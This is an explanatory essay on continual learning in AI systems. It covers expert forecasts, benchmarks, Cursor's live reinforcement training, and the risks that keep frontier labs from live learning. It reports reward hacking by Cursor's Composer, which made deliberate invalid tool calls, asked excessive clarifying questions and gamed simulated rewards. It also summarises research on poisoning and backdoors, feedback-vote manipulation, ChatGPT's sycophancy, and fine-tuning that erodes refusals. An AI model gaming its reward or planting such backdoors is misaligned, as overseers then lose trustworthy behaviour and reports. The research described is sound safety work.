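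Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the problem is important. He told Patel in November 2025 that the term "artificial general intelligence" had misled the field, because a human being isn't an AGI. People have some basic skills but lack most knowledge, and instead "rely on continual learning." He imagined releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little and is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its trial and error after release would be part of making the product. Sutskever expected such a system to bring rapid economic growth, though he thought regulation might prevent it.

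Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, guessed in January 2026 that AI needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and he named continual learning as a likely one. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said DeepMind had already built systems that keep learning in narrow domains such as board games, but that how to combine those methods with large language models was still an open question. Google had just released a feature that personalises its assistant, which he described as baby steps because it only puts the user's data into the context window. He wanted a technique that changes the model itself over time, which he said "has not been cracked yet". He was less worried than Silver and Sutton about running out of data. He saw some truth in the concern but said developers could still get a lot more from the data they had.

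Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been the most relaxed of the three. In an interview that the Big Technology Podcast (2025) released on 30 July, he asked the host to imagine a Nobel laureate who can't read new textbooks or absorb any new information. He said ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology. He also said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems" and would be solved by larger scale and a slightly different way of thinking. People have often repeated "not as difficult as it seems" without the "maybe". He didn't describe the evidence, but he mentioned two approaches. One was a much longer context window, which he saw no reason in principle couldn't hold 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime. The other was a pair of training loops, in which an agent learns within an episode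 and a slower process learns across episodes.

Amodei went further with Patel in early 2026. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and that he seldom heard customers complain that a coding assistant hadn't spent a year at their company. The assistant reads the codebase and learns in minutes what takes a new employee months. Patel objected that programming is unusual because programmers write down most of what a newcomer needs to know. Patel's argument seems to me stronger than Amodei's for video editing, but weaker for law, accounting and other work that relies on documents. Amodei still saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two, but maintained that AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without it.

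Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the *No Priors* podcast.

By early December 2026 the evidence pointed against Douglas. In late May, Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, described a growing sense that continual learning was one of the areas where AI lagged furthest behind people. Anthropic's own best public model of the autumn, Claude Fable 5.2, was another numbered release in November. Douglas never defined "satisfying", so he could still call assistants with much better memory a solution. Patel had left more room for that outcome the previous December, when he forecast that the labs would release something in 2026 and call it continual learning, while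 human-level learning stayed years away.

### Would scale and better notes be enough?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the problem of continual learning is a distraction. He called it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that researchers can't leave it alone. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he wrote that larger systems would become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim. He wrote that language models would still be transformational if they stayed at roughly their level at the time and never gained continual learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's first essay, he said he was less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

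Their case depends on how useful a model's stored notes can become. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that had a stored note about apples in a conversation where apples didn't matter. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always brought up apples, while Claude ignored the note. Older models made Kimi's mistake more often. Since newer ones use memory better, the post forecasts that ordinary note-keeping will give people quite useful continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

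*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another post from early 2026, sets out both sides of the question. AI may not need to store memories the way brains do, just as aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings. But a model learning from its context probably recombines ideas it already has, while changing its weights could let it form new ones. This question is unsettled, and it is the main disagreement between Patel and his critics. If he is right about the saxophone, some skills can't be captured in notes of any length.

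Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, thinks the problem is real but that the claimed breakthroughs don't solve it. He was criticizing Nested Learning, a Google method from November 2025 in which some parts of a network update quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't wipe out the old. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the method's most striking test. The researchers gave a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 model material on two languages with few speakers, first Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model learning from its context lost its Manchu after it was given the Kalamang material, while the version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it.

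That is an improvement in remembering, but Liu told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still chose the material, put it in order and decided when the model should study. For human-level learning, Liu said, a system would have to collect its own data from new experience and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve. The language test didn't measure either ability. The models were also small. The largest one the researchers built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

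### What the Remote Labor Index shows

The best available check on Patel's argument about work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

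This counts against a strong reading of Patel, who thought models were getting impressive much faster than they were getting useful, because paid freelance work is a fair measure of usefulness. The rise also came between one system and a later one, as in Anthropic's speed test, so something other than a single model's failure to learn on the job must have been the main reason agents couldn't finish these projects in 2025. Greenblatt had guessed the same about software. But Patel's forecast about white-collar employment applied only if AI progress stalled, and it didn't.

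Notes may still have contributed to the score. An agent on a long project can write down its plan, its client's requirements and its mistakes, and a single percentage doesn't separate the effect of those files from that of better weights. In either case, Anthropic had set the weights before release.

More importantly, the index measures the part of work where Patel's problem matters least. A freelancer usually does one job for a client who is nearly a stranger and then moves on, while Patel's video editor gets better over six months with the same boss. To test that kind of improvement, someone would have to give an agent fifty jobs in a row from one client, with the client's comments after each. They could then compare a version that keeps notes between jobs, a version whose memory is wiped after each job, and a version that trains on the comments. If the agent with notes improved as fast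 as the one with changing weights, Lambert and Mowshowitz would have a strong case, and banning weight changes would take little away from users. Without such a test, the 41.3 percent result is good evidence of how far frozen models can go but very little evidence of what learning would add.

### The money behind the idea

Investors are already funding this idea. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that announced a $1.1 billion seed round in 2026, reportedly the largest in European history. He told investors that current training methods wouldn't last, and that he would build digital environments in which AI learns without human data or help. His plan is closer to AlphaProof than to a coding assistant that picks up a team's habits, because the AI would learn in simulations that the company controls.

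The valuation of about $5 billion needs some care. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Forbes article, reports that the company raised the money in two steps. Sequoia and others first put in $11 million, at a price that valued the company at about $55 million before the investment. About a month later the company raised $1.1 billion at a price that valued it at $4 billion. The share price had gone up more than seventyfold in a few weeks, and the company had no product and no revenue. One investor who turned Silver down said that the pitch had no slides and no memo. Some later investors, Huxiu suggests, had missed the chance to buy into OpenAI and Anthropic early and didn't want to miss the next one. A person familiar with the deal also said that most of Sequoia's money went in at the higher price, which suggests that the firm did believe in it. (Sequoia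 also hosts the podcast on which Sutton and Javed made their case.)

The company has since spent some of the money on hardware and people. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September it hired six more people, including Google DeepMind veterans, as "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

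Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Of these bets, his plan for a model that learns its job after release is the closest to continual learning. The newest large bet is further from it. In *Our Seed Round*, Jeff Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that Discovery Loop, which he and three colleagues had founded in August, had raised $1.2 billion to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Its investors include Alphabet, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The announcement doesn't describe a product that learns from its users. But AI that solves problems in machine learning helps to build AI, so the California bills and Khanna's plan are more likely to affect Discovery Loop than a company whose assistant remembers its customers' preferences.

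## How much do AI systems in use today learn from their users?

Most AI assistants learn from their users by keeping notes. Products that learn by changing their weights are much rarer. The best-documented case is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and has retrained its models on its users' behaviour several times a day. Most other methods of this kind exist only in research papers, where they are usually tested on models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

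### Notes, skills and training by customers

A memory file can be as simple as one line telling a coding assistant to use the team's logging tool. A skill file holds a procedure. For example, an agent that has worked out how a firm likes its monthly sales report can save the steps, along with a script for the arithmetic, and load them the next month. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. The companies set the rules for saving and loading, and the agent has some choice about what to keep.

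*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests whether the skills an agent saves help it later. The agent works through 100 related subtasks in each of five fields, and after each one it gets feedback and can write or revise its skill files. The researchers compare its results with those of an agent that does each subtask separately.

Some companies can now also train AI on their own staff's judgements. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 17 November 2026) reports that Microsoft has updated Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, so that a customer's experts can rate and comment on records of an agent's actions. The customer can test changes against those ratings and against real results. It can also use reinforcement learning to adapt some models to its own data, while Microsoft runs the computing. An insurer, for example, could have senior claims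 staff mark an agent's decisions every week and then retrain the agent. People at the insurer would still decide when to retrain and whether to use the result, so this is closer to frequent fine-tuning than to live learning.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit every time she types a character or moves her cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the suggestion, and she can accept it by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Whether she accepts or ignores a suggestion is a small piece of evidence about its quality, which Cursor gets without paying anyone for it.

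Bad suggestions interrupt programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases, it should show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used to handle this with a separate filter, a small statistical model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. The filter suppressed any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor wanted to train Tab itself to withhold bad suggestions, which required choosing a reward.

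In Cursor's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

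The training method, called a policy gradient, lets the model vary its behaviour at random and then makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. It only works with data from the version of the model being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect enough new data before it can update the model again. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

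The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was mostly a reduction in unwanted suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by outside developers, called Tab the first successful use of this kind of training to improve a live service.

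### Cursor's Composer model

Composer is a bigger and more interesting case because it is an agent that reads files, runs commands and writes whole changes to a codebase. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its live training.

Like other coding models, Composer does most of its practice in simulated coding environments. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but it is much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. A model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real use avoids both problems. Each cycle has five steps:

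1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, across billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Software turns those responses into rewards. Cursor hasn't published the whole formula, but part of it depends on the edits the model makes.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights, where LoRA would leave the original ones alone.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
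5. If the results are good, users get the new version, and the next cycle collects its data from them.

A cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could start work with one version in the morning and finish with another, without any announcement. This is live learning by any reasonable definition. If cycles ran back to back and the agency running MIRI's draft treaty counted each one separately, there would be about 1,750 training runs a year.

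Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish sample sizes, margins of error or the number of cycles behind them. The measures also reflect user satisfaction more directly than code quality, since an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed a bug in it yet.

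Cursor was unusually open about what went wrong. At first it threw out any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged excessive ones, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept dropping steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

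Both are clear cases of reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users complain and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is only partly convincing, because users can only correct a model if the reward includes what bothers them. Cursor's engineers caught the clarifying questions by watching the edit rate, and the broken tool calls worked as a hack because the system was discarding the evidence of failure. Simulated training also led to unexpected reward hacking when Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the tests.

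The live training refines an already capable model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The signal from users is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make any progress, and one programmer's correction about her team's logging tool has little effect among billions of tokens. The shared model moves towards what programmers accept on average, even if her team prints errors differently, so she still needs her notes file.

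Cursor has said that it wants to tailor Composer to particular organisations and kinds of work, which would make it more like the human editor who learns what Dwarkesh Patel's audience likes. Users now usually respond to an edit within an hour, but Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents work alone for longer. Users would then respond every few hours or less often, though their feedback would be about a finished piece of work.

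### Methods still in the laboratory

Several research groups are trying to build learning into the model itself, so that it needs no company-wide training loop. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, started from a problem with long texts. A standard language model compares every token in its context window with every other, so the cost grows with the square of the length. Titans makes those comparisons only within a short recent stretch of text and leaves the rest to a small memory module, whose weights change as the model reads:

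M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t, where S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

Here M_t is the memory after processing the input x_t, and S_t is the "surprise" that updates it. The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the new input is very different from what came before. θ_t sets the weight of the new surprise, and η_t sets how much earlier surprise carries over.

Suppose the model is reading a server log with ten thousand lines that say "OK", followed by a disk failure and three lines explaining it. The "OK" lines barely change the memory, but the failure changes it a lot. The gradient can shrink quickly after a shock, so the explanation might produce only a small one, but the memory stores those lines too because surprise carries over from the failure. Old content gradually decays to make room.

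Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on language modelling, common-sense reasoning, time series, DNA and finding a planted fact in a very long text. Titans beat standard models with the same context window, roughly matched those given the entire text, and handled more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices vague.

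It is also unclear whether this is learning in the sense that matters here. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a follow-up design, notes that typically nothing carries over to a new text once the memory is cleared, and uses the term "test time memorization" instead. The programmer's logging rule would be gone in the morning unless somebody saved her memory module overnight. Titans changes weights, but in practice it works more like a very long context window that takes little compute.

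Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning* that a standard model has only two speeds. The part that handles the current text updates constantly, and the part that stores long-term knowledge never updates after training. Their model, HOPE, aims for more lasting learning by adding intermediate speeds, and it can partly recover from the slower parts what the faster ones have lost. Another component learns its own update rule, so HOPE changes how it learns as well as what it knows. A rule against self-modifying AI would therefore fit HOPE better than almost any system now sold.

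HOPE beat standard models on several benchmarks covering new languages (including Manchu and Kalamang), new categories arriving one after another, questions about unfamiliar documents, and very long texts. But HOPE is far smaller than commercial models, and Transformer quotes a comment by the roboticist Chris Paxton that it seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks." When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it. When *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapted HOPE to image models in September, the unrestrained self-modifying updates became unstable, and the researchers had to control the size of each step.

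*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a language model to write its own training material. Given new input, such as a passage of text, the model produces a "self-edit" containing training examples and settings. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the model's weights. The researchers test the updated model on the task and use its score as the reward for the self-edit. Over many rounds, the model gets better at writing examples that teach it well.

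In SEAL, a self-edit is more limited than its name suggests. It can only be training data and settings, which people then feed into an update procedure they fixed in advance. The same is true in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, though the paper notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the software around the model.

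Sparse memory fine-tuning, another method from 2025, is meant to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. It needs a model with a bank of memory slots, where each input uses only a few. Training on new information changes only the slots that the information activates most strongly. If a hospital's assistant had to learn a new dosing rule, the update would change the slots that dosing questions use and should not affect its ability to use French.

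### Different kinds of change need different methods

Papers like these usually test their own method on their own tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July study led from the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B using the same procedure. Sparse memory fine-tuning, SEAL, Titans and HOPE were not among the eight. Two methods left the weights unchanged. One repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions, and the other kept a playbook of lessons. Four methods, including plain fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-distillation, changed all the weights. Self-distillation trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own previous answers. Of the last two methods, one compressed information into small add-on parts and the other made temporary changes for each input.

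| Kind of change | Test | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Using tools, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each | Self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three | Rewriting the instructions raised the finance score by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Changed facts | Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026 | Reinforcement learning gained up to 6.2 points on changed facts without losing the unchanged ones | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
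| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting whether a share will rise in the 30 days after the company's annual report, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62 percent on later years, from a baseline near 50 | Reinforcement learning and both note-based methods did worse on later years |
| Results of the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email | A playbook and fine-tuning both beat no learning at every length | Success was close to zero by ten steps |

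The same method can be the best choice for one kind of change and the worst for another. Self-distillation preserves what a model already knows, which helps when it learns one subject after another but hurts when Wikipedia corrects a fact. The study calls the second problem "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning adapted well to changed facts because each answer was clearly right or wrong, but it did badly on shares because the reward was mostly noise. This fits Cursor's experience with Tab, which gets a clear signal hundreds of millions of times a day, as few other applications do.

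The study concludes that notes alone are insufficient in most of these situations, but there are reasons for caution. The rewritten instructions, the best method on changed facts, scored only 0.24 out of 1 on them at the last snapshot and lowered performance on unchanged ones. The 62 percent on shares comes from the end of the sequence, when few later years were left to predict. In the Gmail test, the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger agent's successes, while the playbook came from earlier attempts and went to a larger model, so the comparison isn't fair. An 8-billion-weight model also probably uses notes far less skilfully than Claude or GPT does, and the study warns that the ranking may change for larger models.

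### How much frontier models learn from notes

Three other benchmarks from 2026 tested much stronger models, all with frozen weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents long sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The agent isn't told that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It has 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so an agent that remembers how prices are recorded should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong.

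To separate learning from raw ability, Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once keeping its memory between problems and once resetting it before each problem. They divided the improvement with memory by the largest improvement possible. For example, a system that scores 0.40 out of 1 with resets and 0.55 with memory has made a quarter of the possible improvement.

The best of the 12 systems was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in its context window and no special memory software. It captured 25.4 percent. ACE, the playbook method, captured 8.6 percent when running on GPT-5.4 and cost about twice as much. Most of the best system's gains came from sales forecasting and radio monitoring. Memory made almost no difference in software work on a single codebase, the test closest to the programmer's assistant.

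Some of the failures were very basic. In a talk that became Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa described an agent that predicted sales of bed frames in New York. It learned that its forecast was too high and lowered it. When it learned that the new forecast was too low, it went back to the original number, where a person would have tried something in between.

Newer models may do better. As of 25 November, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still included no model released after April. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Players got five or ten attempts at each game.

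Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players reached higher peak scores than any agent. The best person did, averaging 84.3 against 80.1 for Opus 5.5, but the top three people averaged 79.1. Over all attempts, Opus 5.5 scored 61.0 against the best person's 53.5. It also improved slightly more from early to late attempts, by 23.0 points against 21.6. Claude Opus 5 got worse over time when the software wiped its memory between attempts, but gained 11.4 points when it could see the complete history.

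Summaries could do harm. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one failed attempt led an agent to write itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Patel similarly complained that his coding assistant undid its own improvements after summarising a long session.

Over five or ten attempts at a game, then, a frozen model with good records can learn about as well as a capable person. Real jobs are harder. The *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 set-ups on 120 sequences of five work assignments in 89 professional roles. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of sequences. Detailed feedback and a second try added a median of 5.3 points. But failing an assignment locks the later ones, so these figures reflect both poor learning and inability to do the work.

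None of the three benchmarks includes a version that trains on feedback, a comparison that would settle Patel's argument with his critics. Asawa said his team left it out of Continual Learning Bench because few weight-changing systems could yet learn well enough for realistic tasks, and because the team lacked the chips. He expects another year or two of easy gains from notes, but he thinks that weight changes will work better than notes in the long run and that developers may have to train models from scratch to be good learners.

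Current AI products keep private notes for each user. Cursor frequently updates a shared model using the averaged behaviour of all its users. Microsoft's customers can adapt a model to their own organisation by running batch updates themselves. The assistant Patel wanted, whose weights would adapt to one office's habits after a few dozen corrections, is still at the research stage.

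## Why have frontier developers been slow to let models learn live from users?

Cursor retrains a model on its users' behaviour several times a day, so live learning is possible with today's methods. OpenAI and Google have far more users than Cursor, yet the weights behind their chatbots stay fixed between updates. Lab leaders have said little about why. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that nobody had found the right technique, and Dario Amodei argued in 2025 and again in early 2026 that AI companies could do very well without continual learning. Both were talking about AI that learns as well as a person does, so their remarks don't explain why a big lab would avoid Cursor's simpler method. Two public failures and many small experiments provide better evidence.

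### Manipulation

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Microsoft promised on the bot's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours trolls got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that Tay would come back only when the company could "better anticipate malicious intent".

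Microsoft's Tay is good evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot for fun, but weak evidence about how easily they can retrain one. People usually say Tay learned bigotry from its users, which is only partly right. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, so some of the worst tweets were echoes that a frozen model with the same feature would also have posted. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes an account that began by parroting people and ended up writing offensive tweets of its own. It is unclear how much the underlying model changed in the few hours this took.

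An attacker who poisons a model slips bad examples into its training data. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make big models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

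Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, though 100 were not. The models wrote normally until they encountered a trigger, then produced nonsense. The largest models were as vulnerable as the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data.

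A backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense is not very dangerous, and the figure of 250 may not hold for a model with a trillion weights. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used fine-tuning to plant a more dangerous backdoor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

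This is bad news for a company that hopes its many honest users will drown out the dishonest ones. But Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write training examples, while a chatbot's users can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues asked whether one ordinary user could do damage this way. They simulated a company that retrains its chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, mostly using Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The standard set-up had 2,000 votes, one in ten of them the attacker's.

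The attacker tried to make the model believe in an imaginary animal called a wag. On multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim 5 percent of the time before the attack and up to 65 percent after it. With false financial news, 100 planted votes had a measurable effect, and the attack still succeeded 73 percent of the time when those votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The untouched model picked the false answer 34 percent of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that dilution does so little because the planted votes all push the model in one direction, while the honest votes push in many unrelated directions and don't cancel them.

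The attack was much weaker when the questions were open-ended. Asked what a wag is, the model went back to its original answer in all the smaller experiments. Even when the attacker cast half of 10,000 votes, the model gave the false answer only 16 percent of the time. A second training method had effects of about 11 percent on multiple choice and 5 percent on open questions, which the researchers call comparable but which look a lot smaller. The exception was careless code, where 60 percent of the model's open-ended solutions switched off a security check on internet connections after the attack. It seems easier to push a model towards a bad habit it already partly has than to teach it a new falsehood, and this matters most for coding assistants, the products closest to live learning.

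Providers can defend themselves by limiting the influence of any one account, or by looking for groups of votes that all push the same way. Hillel and colleagues warned the major providers, whose systems may already include such safeguards. But filtering takes time, and a company on Cursor's schedule would have about five hours for it.

### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025 without any attack, because its users liked being agreed with. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives an unusually detailed account.

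GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI trained the model further, using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, whether they were safe and whether users liked them. A candidate model then had to get through automated tests, safety checks, conversations with expert staff (which OpenAI calls "vibe checks") and an A/B test on a small number of users.

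The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a user who angrily writes that he is about to quit his job may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages him. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked good alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the votes had probably amplified the shift, but did not attribute it to them alone.

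The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

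The tests had missed the problem for reasons that also apply to live learning. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault. Testing a model with the same measure of success used to train it can't show much about whether that measure is good. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the metrics were good. It later called this "the wrong call".

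All of this happened in an ordinary batch update, where testers could try the finished candidate before its release. Live learning would leave less time to catch such a fault, and the testers who felt a vague unease would probably never have had the chance to say so. Four days passed between the start of the release and the start of the rollback. In that time, a company on Cursor's five-hour cycle would have shipped about 19 more versions, each trained on people's reactions to the one before, so users who enjoyed the flattery would have been training the next version to flatter them more.

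In its first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, reproduced in a post on its community forum). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). OpenAI still described the signal as often useful, but promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add an optional trial phase for some updates. Each of these measures puts a person between the feedback and the public, which slows releases. The company also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", a rule that would be hard to follow for a product with five launches a day.

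Learning live from users is easier with code than with conversation. Cursor noticed its model's reward hacking partly because it could count how often the model made an edit. There is no similar measure of whether a chatbot gave someone good advice about their job.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Even if every user is honest and the reward is sound, updating a model's weights can undo the safety training that teaches it to refuse, for example, requests for help with making a weapon. This is a kind of catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have found it after training on harmless data.

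*SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, but its refusal rate for harmful requests on a standard test fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models also became substantially less safe after training on school maths problems, though less so than after training on harmful material. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, at least in the range researchers have tested. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data substantially raised harmfulness scores in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

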